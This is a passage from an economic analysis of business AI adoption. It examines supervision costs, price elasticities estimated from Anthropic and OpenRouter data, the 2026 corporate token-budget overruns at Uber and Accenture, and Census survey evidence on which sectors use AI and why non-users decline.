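On this evidence, current models are not good enough to do most business work without supervision. Better models may reduce errors faster than they reduce the need for supervision, because the remaining errors are harder to see. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but says its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes or invented facts.

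In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on tax work, a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. A checker could verify every sentence of the answer and still miss the omission unless they already knew the rule, so the firm would have to pay for a checker with most of an adviser's knowledge.

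People who blame organisation reply that firms leave models unused even where they do well. The rising-tide study offers some support. Models succeeded on about 68 percent of text-based tasks in construction and production, but only 56 percent of those in computing and mathematics. Yet software developers are among the heaviest users of AI, ahead of construction firms, which suggests that capability does not decide who uses it.

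The comparison is not quite fair, because paperwork is a small part of a builder's job and developers can run automatic tests that find many of a model's errors. But it still shows that a higher success rate is not enough to bring about adoption. A very high rate is not always necessary, either. In the invoice example, a model that was wrong one time in ten cut costs by two-thirds even though the clerk checked everything. If a firm with enough invoices still processes them all by hand, something other than the model's error rate is keeping it from saving money, such as company information that the model can't reach.

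Managers seem to distinguish between routine and complex work much as the tests would suggest. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, nearly half of them in manufacturing. A random half were asked about standardised tasks, and the rest about complex tasks that need judgement and knowledge of the context. Those asked about complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, but they rated human oversight only 0.15 points more important. This suggests that many would supervise routine output almost as closely as difficult output, which would use up much of the saving on routine work.

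### Extraction, classification, reconciliation and customer replies

The routine task that models can do most safely now is extraction, which means copying facts such as dates and amounts from documents into fields. Firms can often catch the errors by checking other records. For example, an invoice total should match an order, and a customer number should exist in the database. Entering the same data by operating another program's screens is less reliable. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and took about 40 minutes on each, although these tasks are longer than filling in a single form. Where possible, a firm should have the model read the document and conventional software write the record.

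Classification has no such check, because nothing in a letter proves that it is a complaint. Whether a model is reliable enough depends on what happens to a misfiled item. If a colleague simply forwards it to the right department, the firm can check a sample and accept the rest. If the category determines whether the firm pays a claim, a person needs to review at least the refusals. The benchmarks offer little direct evidence on either task, since they mostly test harder work, so a trial on the firm's own documents is better evidence than any published score.

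In reconciliation, such as matching payments to invoices, ordinary software has long matched the payments whose amounts and reference numbers agree. A model can propose and explain matches for the rest, such as when a customer has paid two invoices at once or deducted a discount. Arithmetic can show whether the amounts add up but not whether the customer was entitled to the discount, so the final decision on such exceptions still belongs with staff.

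Replying to customers is even harder, because customers see mistakes before staff do. Models can draft answers for staff to send, and can answer simple questions about opening hours or delivery dates on their own. Two companies that relied more heavily on AI found that they needed more people than they had planned. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system that it said had reduced calls. The staff union said calls were rising, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant.

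Publishers and lawyers have had similar trouble with unchecked AI text. Fortune (2026) describes inaccurate AI-written stories published under made-up names at CNET and Sports Illustrated, and a law firm that apologised in 2025 after invented citations turned up in a bankruptcy filing. All these cases involved older models, and today's would probably make fewer such mistakes. But even with the older model, the law firm could have caught the invented citations by looking them up before filing.

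## How AI use responds to its price

If price keeps firms from giving more work to AI, they should use it less for tasks that cost more, and a price cut should bring in a lot of new work. Anthropic can check part of this directly because it sees both what customers ask its models to do and what each request costs. Economists have also estimated the response to price using data from a public marketplace for models. In 2026, many large companies ran up AI bills they hadn't planned for, and their reactions show what firms give up when AI spending strains their budgets.

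### One million requests to Claude

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied one million API requests from August 2025, drawn at random from a pool of customers who made up about half of the use of Anthropic's own API. An automated system matched each request to a task in the O*NET database of occupations. The report then compared each task's frequency with the average cost of its requests. Costs vary largely because some tasks need much more text than others. For example, answers to questions about a shop's merchandise were about a quarter as long as revised business plans.

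Across broad occupational groups, a 1 percent higher cost went with 3 percent more use. Computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks, yet they accounted for 44 percent of all requests. Programming costs more because it involves long texts, but customers still use AI for it because models do it well, firms value it highly, and it is easy to hand over, since the code is already in one place.

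The researchers then compared tasks within the same occupational group, adjusting for whether people tend to delegate the whole task or work through it with the model. In this comparison, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with 0.29 percent less use, so a task that cost twice as much came up about 18 percent less often. The two results are compatible because customers use Claude far more for programming than for sales, but among programming tasks they use it somewhat less for the more expensive ones.

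Appel and colleagues conclude that cost plays an "immaterial role" in what businesses use Claude for, and that the model's capabilities and the value of the work matter more. They describe the −0.29 estimate as preliminary.

### What the requests leave out

The estimate is little help in predicting what would happen if Anthropic cut its prices, because it measures each task's share of all requests. If a price cut led customers to double their use for every task, the shares would stay the same. The researchers note that they study differences between tasks, not how total use of Claude responds to competitors' prices.

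The sample also includes only existing customers and tasks they have already tried. The insurer that would have to pay 20 cents to sort a document, when sorting it is worth only 5 cents, sends no requests, so its million documents don't appear in the data. This matters a great deal for the narrow claim, because if high prices exclude a class of work, the remaining work is worth much more than it costs, and customers will seem not to care about price.

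Differences in value between tasks probably also hide part of the response to price. A long tender document costs more to draft than a short memo but is also worth more. Comparing tasks within the same occupational group removes only some of this difference, so the effect of price alone is probably stronger than −0.29.

Each record also covers only one request and its answer, which may be a single step in a longer job. If an agent sends 50 requests to fix one bug, the fix can count as 50 uses, each with the cost of one step. This makes programming look more common, and a finished programming job look cheaper, than it really is.

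Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that capability matters more than price, because its best models cost more than most competitors'. But it published the underlying data, so other researchers can test the result.

### Paying more for valuable work

A later report in the same series, by Anthropic (2026), covers which models customers chose in February 2026. Opus was then the most capable of the three main classes of Claude models, and it cost the most per token. On the API, the share of requests that went to Opus was 2.8 percentage points higher for every additional $10 in the hourly wage that American workers earn for the task. On Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, it was 1.5 points higher. Claude.ai users chose Opus for 34 percent of software developers' tasks but only 12 percent of tutors' tasks.

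Customers use Opus more for better-paid tasks, so they seem to save the expensive model for work that justifies its price. If they didn't care about price, they would use the best model for everything except tasks where speed mattered more. The pattern is weaker on Claude.ai, which fits this explanation because subscribers pay a fixed fee and only have to watch their usage limits, while API customers pay for each token. But better-paid tasks also tend to be harder, so some customers may choose Opus because the cheaper model fails. The pattern is also fairly weak on the API, where the share using Opus is only about eight percentage points higher for a task that pays $50 an hour than for one that pays $20.

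The finding suggests that customers with low-value work respond to price by choosing a cheaper model and still have AI do the work. If customers use the cheapest models for their least valuable tasks, and use AI for those tasks only occasionally, low cost appears together with low use in the data. This is another reason to think that the true response to price is stronger than the 2025 estimate of −0.29.

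### Estimates from an API marketplace

Independent estimates come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models. Its customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses these data to compare hosting companies that sell the same open-weight model at different prices. A simple comparison across models would make price seem to matter less than it does, because better models cost more and also attract more users.

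Comparing all models and hosts on the same day gives an elasticity of −0.55. Controlling for differences between models changes it to −1.08. The preferred estimate, which also controls for each host's lasting advantages and each model's daily fluctuations, is −1.11.

Total use of AI must respond less to price than this. When one host cuts its price by 10 percent and its use grows by 11 percent, much of the growth comes from customers who switch from other hosts of the same model and may not be doing any more work with AI. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly by price, so the estimate includes some automatic switching. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They leave open whether price cuts could raise it over several years, since firms need time to decide what to use the models for. Two of the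 four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin also works at Amazon. Both companies sell inference.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compare different models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to May 2026 and find a price elasticity of about −0.7. They don't regard it as a causal effect. Expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Theory also gives reason to think customers are more sensitive than −0.7 implies. A seller that faces an elasticity between zero and −1 can increase its revenue and serve fewer tokens by raising its price, so it should keep raising it unless it is holding prices low to win customers.

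Capability has a much larger effect than price in their data. Halving a model's price goes with about 60 percent more use, while an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share by about 15. The models customers used improved by roughly one standard deviation in a year. This is strong evidence that customers choose models by capability, but weaker evidence about how much work they give to AI in total, because a customer who moves the same job from an old model to a better one adds nothing to the total.

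OpenRouter's customers differ from conventional firms, which affects both studies. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that the marketplace classifies by use, finance for 2.5 percent, and legal work for 0.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues note that large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent, and that the remaining customers are probably the most sensitive to both price and capability. An insurer that has spent months testing a model inside its claims software won't switch to another just because it is 10 percent cheaper.

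The figures for individual uses are more informative about office work. In the data up to May 2025, an increase of one standard deviation in capability multiplied a model's share relative to its alternatives by about 20 in programming, about nine in finance and between four and five in legal work. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 customers paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens for legal uses and 17 cents for translation, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. At 16 cents, reading a 60,000-word claim file costs just over a cent. Customers with this kind of work had already found cheap models they considered good enough.

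### Signs of latent demand

Some cheap models seem to have brought in new work. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models mainly attract new use while others mainly take it from existing models. Fradkin's later paper with Demirer, which replaces that study, found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both inexpensive, gained many users without an immediate drop in the use of other models.

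OpenRouter's study, *State of AI* (2026), describes demand as inelastic overall but says that the very low prices and high speed of some models led people to use them for far more tasks. It adds that many other models priced near zero attracted little use because they were not reliable enough or didn't suit any particular job. Low prices therefore increased use only where the model could also do the work. OpenRouter takes a percentage of what its customers spend, so it has an interest in growing use, but the finding about little-used models reflects poorly on its cheapest products.

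### What the elasticities mean for spending and value

As with the insurer's claim summaries in the first section, a price cut raises total spending only if use grows proportionally more than the price falls, so the dividing line is an elasticity of −1. For larger price changes, if the elasticity ε stays the same throughout, multiplying the price by x multiplies

use by x^ε and spending by x^(1 + ε)

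The table applies this to a halving of the price, where x is 0.5.

| Study | What it compares | Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | Similar tasks on Anthropic's API | −0.29 | +22% | −39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models on OpenRouter | −0.7 | +62% | −19% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model on OpenRouter | −1.11 | +116% | +8% |

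The dividing line matters most to vendors, because a price cut that lowers total spending also lowers their combined revenue. Customers gain from lower prices either way, but the elasticity determines how much of the gain comes from new work. Suppose a firm spends $100 a month on tokens and the price halves. The firm saves $50 on existing work and takes on new tasks, each worth more than the new price but less than the old one. These new tasks are worth about $5 more than they cost if the elasticity is −0.29, and about $22 more if it is −1.11. On either estimate, the firm benefits mainly from a smaller bill for existing work, whereas people who say that cheaper AI would release a great deal of value mean value from new work.

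The long-run response could be much larger. Between February 2024 and October 2026, use of OpenRouter grew from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens a week. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about 70 percent a year, which is roughly 25-fold over the period. If the fall in price had caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity would be almost −3. But OpenRouter also won new customers, and coding agents began to use far more tokens per job, so price clearly wasn't the only cause. Nobody has yet separated these causes, so the estimates in the table are better evidence about the next few months than about the next five years.

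Firms can also be sensitive to total cost yet respond weakly to token prices if inference is a small share of that cost. In the invoice example, inference makes up 20 cents of the $1.00 cost of processing each invoice, so a 1 percent rise in token prices raises the total cost by only 0.2 percent. If firms reduced their use by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in total cost, their elasticity with respect to token prices would be only −0.3, close to Anthropic's estimate. For the case files in the first section, where inference is 80 percent of the cost, the same sensitivity to total cost would give an elasticity of −1.2. Low estimates are therefore evidence against the narrow claim but not against the broad one, and they suggest that token prices should matter most to firms that run agents for a long time. Several of those firms received very large bills in 2026.

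### The bills of spring 2026

In early 2026, some technology executives encouraged staff to use as many tokens as they could, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reports that Meta held an internal competition that rewarded token use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. By July, companies had noticed the cost. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a company whose 20,000 developers each use $200 of tokens a month, for a monthly total of $4 million.

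Uber gave its engineers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in December 2025 and used up its 2026 budget for AI tools within four months, according to Huxiu's Chinese business report *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026). About 95 percent of its engineers used AI coding tools every month, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each.

Uber's bill for the tools was far above the plan but small compared with the cost of its engineers. The company hasn't published the size of the budget, but Huxiu estimates that it spent $24 million in the four months, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. Uber spent $3.4 billion on research and development in 2025, so if the estimate is right, the tools cost about 2 percent of what it normally spends on development in four months.

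Part of the problem was that the people who used the tokens didn't pay for them. An engineer who can start a long agent run at no personal cost will keep doing so until the next run has almost no value, even if the company pays $20 for it. Fixed subscriptions had kept some employers from seeing these costs too. McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* describes vendors' move from per-user fees to charges based on use. DoNews' *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, made this change at about the time Uber introduced its limits, and that developers protested. For firms moved to usage-based plans, the price of one more request rose from zero even if list prices stayed the same.

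### Who cut back, and what they gave up

Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, according to DoNews, which cites Bloomberg and an Uber spokesperson. The limit is often described as $1,500 per employee, but an engineer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000 a month, and staff can ask for more in special cases. Most engineers had been spending between $500 and $2,000, so the limit mainly affects the heaviest users.

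Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that by August Uber's agents handled 9.4 times as many requests a week as in February, while total AI spending had been stable since April. The cost per 1,000 requests with the same model had fallen by nearly 34 percent from its April peak.

Uber achieved this without waiting for its vendors to cut prices:

- It sends small tasks to cheaper models and has experimented with open-weight models.
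- It limits a session to 400,000 tokens, even where the model accepts a million, so an agent can't keep sending an ever longer record of its earlier steps.
- It keeps repeated text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left a session idle for longer than that.
- It shows engineers the running cost of a session while they work.

The figures come from a blog post by an Uber engineer, and a request isn't the same as a finished piece of work. The dates also don't match exactly, since the growth in use starts in February and the stable spending in April. But Uber clearly solved a serious problem with the price of AI by paying less for each request instead of making fewer requests.

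Less is known about the other companies. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, that Meta was restraining staff spending on tools from Anthropic and other vendors, and that Walmart had capped AI use. Amazon abolished a leaderboard that ranked employees by AI use. These measures limit how much AI staff can use, but none of the companies gave it up.

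Accenture, a large consulting firm, seemed to go furthest. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that the firm had limited employees to $29 per month, although some had been spending as much as $1,000. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) adds that Accenture pays the $29 per person centrally, and that anything above it needs approval and is charged to a project's budget. Accenture told Forbes that it had not set a hard limit. At least one employee reportedly lost access altogether, but the main effect is that managers now have to decide whether a client project justifies the cost.

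Accenture had earlier asked staff to stop using AI for basic tasks because of rising costs, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap*. This is the closest evidence from 2026 for the narrow claim, because these are the simple tasks for which cheaper AI is supposed to increase use. But the problem may be the price of the particular model staff used. Wang observed that many users choose Opus for everything, including emails, which a small model can write for a fraction of a cent. A firm in that position can solve its problem by changing the default model, even if prices don't fall.

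### What the surveys measured

McKinsey reported in July 2026 that 93 percent of the organisations it surveyed had exceeded their AI budgets. The survey had only 75 respondents in five industries, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*, so about 70 organisations were over budget. McKinsey sells advice on controlling technology costs and benefits when managers worry about them.

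Exceeding a budget mainly shows that a firm predicted its AI use badly. Most of the same respondents expected to increase their AI spending by at least 25 percent over the next year, so they probably don't think AI costs more than it is worth. At most about a quarter had well-developed methods for tracking their spending. McKinsey also estimates that firms can save 20 to 30 percent by managing their use carefully, largely by the same means Uber used.

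McKinsey asked more directly whether cost was a limit in its broader annual survey. About 20 percent of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, ITPro reports. About one in ten said this for each of chatbots, agents and coding agents. By contrast, according to another ITPro headline from 2026, 89 percent of enterprises have scaled back AI deployments over token costs.

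Both figures can be true. A firm that postpones one of its 20 projects has scaled back, but its managers may not feel that cost constrains its use of AI in general. The 20 percent figure is the better guide to how often cost is the binding constraint, though it is probably too high, since a firm can feel constrained by cost and still be held back more by something else. Still, 20 percent is a substantial minority, and running costs matter to many firms that have got past the first trials.

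### What coding bills show about other industries

Most of the spending that caused alarm in 2026 was on software development, and most of the companies that reported it were technology or consulting firms. AT&T is a telephone company, but the tool it restricted was a coding assistant. The large firms Wang described were also worried about their developers' bills.

Routine office work uses far fewer tokens than coding. Even with Fable 5.2, an insurer could answer a million letters for roughly $15,000, or about a cent and a half each. An Uber engineer who reaches the limit on one coding tool spends that much in ten months. The insurer would spend far more on people to check the letters, so the budget cuts at Uber or Meta give it little reason to expect token prices to be a problem.

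Price doesn't seem to be discouraging conventional industries either. In McKinsey's annual survey, 60 percent of respondents expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year, and those in pharmaceuticals, insurance and banking were the most likely to say so. These plans may partly reflect enthusiasm or pressure from competitors, as technology firms' token bills did in the spring. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that price is the main reason such firms don't use AI more.

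The experience of 2026 is more relevant to conventional firms that want agents to do long jobs, such as preparing insurance cases from start to finish. Their costs would look more like Uber's, with tokens as a large part of the total and a bill that is hard to predict. They could use the same remedies, but someone would have to choose a model for each task, shorten the agents' records and set up the cache. Uber has thousands of engineers who can do this, but a wholesaler with two IT staff would have to buy an agent from a vendor that has already done it, or pay full price for wasted tokens.

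## Which sectors use AI, and why other firms do not

Most American firms don't use AI in their business. Government surveys record which firms do and the reasons others give for not using it. If price were holding conventional industries back, cost should rank high among those reasons.

### Use by sector and size

The main source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million firms and carried a supplement on AI in the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 firms answered the supplement, roughly 10 percent of those asked. Eighteen percent used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32 percent, so about a third of employees work for a firm that uses AI, though they may not all use it themselves.

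Use has grown since then. *The New AI Divide* (2026), an analysis of the same survey by the office-space company WeWork, found that 17.7 percent of firms used AI in January 2026 and 21.7 percent in July. In December, Fortune reported Census figures showing that about a quarter of firms did. Firms have predicted this growth fairly well. In January, 22.4 percent expected to be using AI by July, slightly more than the share that did.

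| Sector | Firms using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 43.7% | July 2026 |
| Professional and technical services | 37.6% | July 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | July 2026 |
| Real estate | 29.0% | July 2026 |
| Health care | 24.7% | July 2026 |
| All sectors | 21.7% | July 2026 |
| Retail | about 14% | May 2026 |
| Manufacturing | in the lower half of sectors | Winter 2025–26 |
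| Construction, transport | among the lowest | Winter 2025–26 |

The retail figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The last two rows come from the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which ranks sectors nationally. Hotels and restaurants were also far behind in the survey's early rounds. The information sector includes software publishers and internet companies, so its lead partly reflects the technology industry. The sectors below it rank roughly by how much of their work is reading and writing.

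Larger firms use AI more, but use varies less by firm size than by sector. In July, 20.8 percent of firms with one to four employees used it, compared with 30.5 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 38.8 percent of those with 250 or more. If using AI usually meant connecting a model to the firm's own software, fixed costs would probably make the gap between small and large firms much wider. That one in five of the smallest firms uses AI suggests that much of this use needs little set-up, as with a chatbot subscription.

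Figures for one size of firm within one sector are less reliable. WeWork reports that from January to July, AI use fell by 10 points to 42 percent at the largest finance and insurance firms and rose by 11 points to 63 percent at those with 100 to 249 employees. These changes are more likely to be due to chance than a sign that bigger companies aren't always ahead, as WeWork suggests. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that even the estimates for whole sectors have standard errors of one to three percentage points, and these groups are much smaller.

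### Why estimates range from 18 to 78 percent

The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several American surveys from late 2025. In a survey of executives, firms employing 78 percent of workers used some form of AI, and firms employing 54 percent used generative AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 percent of the labour force used generative AI.

TechInformed, a technology news site, attributes the gap between the 78 percent and the Census Bureau's 18 percent to large employers, but they explain only a small part of it. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 percent of American firms but 56.2 percent of employment, so they count for much more when the results are weighted by employment. Weighting the Census Bureau's own data this way raises its figure to 32 percent, which leaves 46 of the 60 points unexplained. The rest must come from differences in who answers, what the survey counts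 as AI, and how it words the question. For example, an executive may know about a project that the person who fills in the Census form does not.

The wording of a survey question alone can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in any business function. Goldschlag puts the share of businesses using AI at 10 percent in September under the old question and 17.3 percent in November under the new one. A furniture maker that used AI to write advertisements and sort job applications would probably have answered no in September and yes in November, even if its use of AI had not changed.

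The Census Bureau made the change after interviewing respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some firms didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others said they didn't use AI, but the interviews showed they used it for hiring, accounting or project management.

The two series can't be joined. Under the old question, AI use rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, or about three percentage points a year. Under the new one, it has risen about seven points in a year. Adoption may have sped up, but the new question also covers kinds of use that the old one left out, and these may have been growing faster all along. The old question is arguably the better measure of whether AI has reached a firm's main work, while the new one covers the routine office work that current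 models do best.

Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, found that 46.6 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in December 2025. Payment records avoid confusion over the wording of survey questions, but they miss the use of free chatbots and count a single subscription as adoption. Ramp's customers also chose a financial technology company to manage their spending, so they probably adopt new software sooner than most firms.

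### The reasons non-users give

Firms that do not plan to use AI in the next six months give their reasons in the AI supplement to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025). They can choose as many as apply from ten specific reasons. "Too expensive" and "AI is not applicable to this business" are separate options.

According to WeWork, 61.6 percent of these firms nationally said AI was not applicable, 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, 20.7 percent cited privacy or security, and 13 percent cited the immaturity of the technology. WeWork does not list cost among the leading reasons. The clearest figure for cost is from North Carolina, where about 7 percent of firms without plans to use AI called it too expensive and about 63 percent called it not applicable (Smith, *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*). The state's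 figures for AI use and plans are within about a percentage point of the national ones, so the national share that cites cost is probably similar.

In North Carolina, 56 percent of firms don't plan to use AI, and 7 percent of those cite cost, which is only about 4 percent of all firms in the state. Undecided firms were also asked for their reasons. If 7 percent of them cite cost too, the share rises to about 5.5 percent.

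This is strong evidence that cost isn't what stops most firms from starting to use AI, but it is much less informative about firms that have already started. An insurer whose marketing staff use a chatbot counts as a user, so the supplement has no data on why it doesn't have an agent prepare its claims. Cost seems to matter more at that stage, since 20 percent of McKinsey's respondents felt constrained by it. The latent demand described in the narrow claim may therefore be mostly in firms that already use AI, which this question doesn't cover.

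European surveys offer different answer options. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. It asks about obstacles only at firms that have considered using AI, and the options include high costs, a lack of expertise, and incompatible equipment or software. An owner who has never considered using AI would probably choose "not applicable" in the American survey but isn't asked the question in the European one. Cost will therefore look more important in Europe even if firms there think the same way American firms do.

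The UK's Office for National Statistics included a more direct option for firms that didn't know what they would use AI for. In its survey of management practices for 2023, 39 percent of firms named difficulty in identifying activities or uses for AI as a barrier, 21 percent named cost, and 16 percent named expertise. Cost ranks higher than in North Carolina, but well behind difficulty finding a use.

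### What "not applicable" means

A firm may say that AI is not applicable because it has no suitable task, because it doesn't know what AI could do, or because nobody sells a product worth its price. The first is the only case in which neither cheaper nor better AI would matter to the firm.

Among firms that don't plan to use AI, 63.3 percent of those with one to four employees chose "not applicable", as did 42.2 percent of those with 250 or more. Many small firms do have little for a language model to do. Two roofers who write a few quotes a week would save perhaps half an hour with a chatbot, and might reasonably decide not to use one. But a company with 250 employees has invoices, payroll questions and job applications, so "not applicable" can't mean that it has no text for a model to read. The person answering may have thought only of the company's main product.

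There is good evidence that firms misjudge this. In the interviews that led to the new wording, some businesses that used AI said they didn't. In the winter of 2025–26, 22.6 percent of firms reported that employees used AI for work tasks, but only 17.9 percent reported using it as a business. Managers who don't notice that their employees already use AI could easily also miss tasks that it could do.

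The answers have also changed since the Census Bureau's first AI supplement two years earlier, when about 81 percent of firms without plans to use AI called it not applicable and about 7 percent said they lacked knowledge of it. The share calling it not applicable has since fallen by about 19 points, and the share citing a lack of knowledge has tripled. This comparison is rough, because the supplement now asks about all business functions and, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), the bureau also changed the wording and the rules for who sees which question. But whether firms learned more about AI or just understood the question better, many of the earlier "not applicable" answers can't have meant that the firm had no use for AI.

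Admitted ignorance can't explain all of these answers. At least about 40 percent of the firms without plans to use AI called it not applicable without saying they lacked knowledge. This minimum assumes that every firm that cited a lack of knowledge also chose "not applicable". Some of these firms are probably right, while others don't know how AI could help them, just as the Indian mill owners had never heard of some standard practices.

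It is harder to rule out that some firms answer "not applicable" when the real problem is price. Small firms readily call technology expensive. *Small Business and Technology* (Wade, Hansen and Oldstone, 2025), a survey by an American small-business association, found that 20 percent of owners who had not introduced new or improved technology of any kind said it cost too much. That is nearly three times the share of North Carolina firms that said this about AI, although the two surveys asked different questions. Only 5 percent of these owners blamed the cost of financing.

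Cost also ranked much higher among American factories before language models became common. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, which avoids the problem of firms that don't reply. In 2021, 22.8 percent of the plants used some AI, though most of those used it very little. The most common barriers were cost and the lack of an applicable use, followed by a lack of expertise. Industrial AI often has to fit a particular production line, so its fixed costs are closer to those of the vision systems than to a chatbot's.

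A firm also can't call a product too expensive if nobody has offered it one. A wholesaler with 5,000 invoices would lose money on a connected system, but its owner has probably never asked for a quote and would say that AI doesn't apply. Some of the 62 percent are likely to be in this position. For them, the obstacle is the total cost of adoption, as in the broad claim. The narrow claim fits this answer worst, because a firm that has never looked for a use for AI hasn't compared token prices.

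An experiment could separate these meanings better than another survey. Researchers could offer some randomly chosen non-users a free subscription, and others the same subscription plus a day of help finding uses for it. If the free subscription alone led to regular use, price was the obstacle. If only the second group used it regularly, the firms had lacked knowledge or time.

### What the users do with it

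Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Adopters use it least in production, distribution and purchasing. Among firms whose employees use generative AI, 85 percent report that employees write or edit with it, and about half report that employees use it to search for information or technical help. Firms use AI much more for drafting than for the kind of high-volume processing in the invoice example.

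AI rarely takes over employees' tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that 66 percent of firms use AI only to support employees' tasks, but this figure seems to leave out many users. In the North Carolina Department of Commerce's national figures, 51.5 percent of firms that use AI said it had neither taken over, supported nor added a task. Only 10.1 percent said it had taken over a task an employee used to do, and 71 percent of those said it had taken over only a small number. If 18 percent of firms use AI, about one firm in 200 has given it a moderate or large number of its employees' tasks.

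More users, 16.1 percent, said AI had replaced software or equipment. In those cases AI has to compete on cost with the software rather than with a clerk. If ordinary software already sorts a firm's letters for a tenth of a cent each, a model that does the same job for a cent is a poor bargain, even though a clerk would cost 50 times as much as the model.

### Large listed companies

One might expect large companies to have gone much further with AI than small firms, because they have more money, staff and work to use it on. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines companies in an index of the largest listed American firms. Four of the five researchers work at MIT FutureTech. The team collected the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report to the stock market regulator from 2016 to 2025, and used the language model GPT-5-mini to rate them from 1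 to 5. A 1 means no sign of current use, 2 means exploration, 3 means use in specific products or processes, 4 means production use with an expected financial result, and 5 means that AI is central to the company's strategy and deeply integrated in its operations.

In 2025, 11 percent of the companies received a 5 and another 10 percent a 4, up from a combined 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies are about 15 percent of the sample but two-thirds of the companies with deep integration, which implies that only about 4 percent of companies in other sectors have reached that level.

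| Industry group, 2025 | No current use mentioned (1) | Exploration or specific uses (2–3) | Production use or deep integration (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| Health care equipment and services | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| Transportation | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| Consumer services | 26% | 58% | 16% |
| Retailing | 24% | 65% | 12% |
| Insurance | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| Energy | 55% | 36% | 9% |
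| Banks | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| Capital goods | 24% | 69% | 6% |
| Materials | 37% | 63% | 0% |

Banks and insurers handle huge amounts of text and can easily afford tokens. Almost all of them use or explore AI, yet fewer than one in ten has reached the top two levels. Transportation does better than its low rank among all firms would suggest, perhaps because a parcel company has far more data and engineers than a local haulier. Some of the groups are very small, so a few companies can change the percentages a lot.

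The scale measures what companies tell investors, which may differ from what they do. Companies may not make materially false statements in these reports, but they don't have to mention every use of AI. Yu and colleagues call level 3 a pilot stage, but one of their examples is Fiserv, a payments company that says it already uses AI for customer service and against fraud. FedEx received a 4 for a passage about tests of sorting robots and "new opportunities" for efficiency. A bank with a useful but unremarkable document system could therefore score lower than a company with ambitious plans. The scores rank industries much as the Census survey does, with a correlation of 0.76, but this doesn't show that the levels are right.

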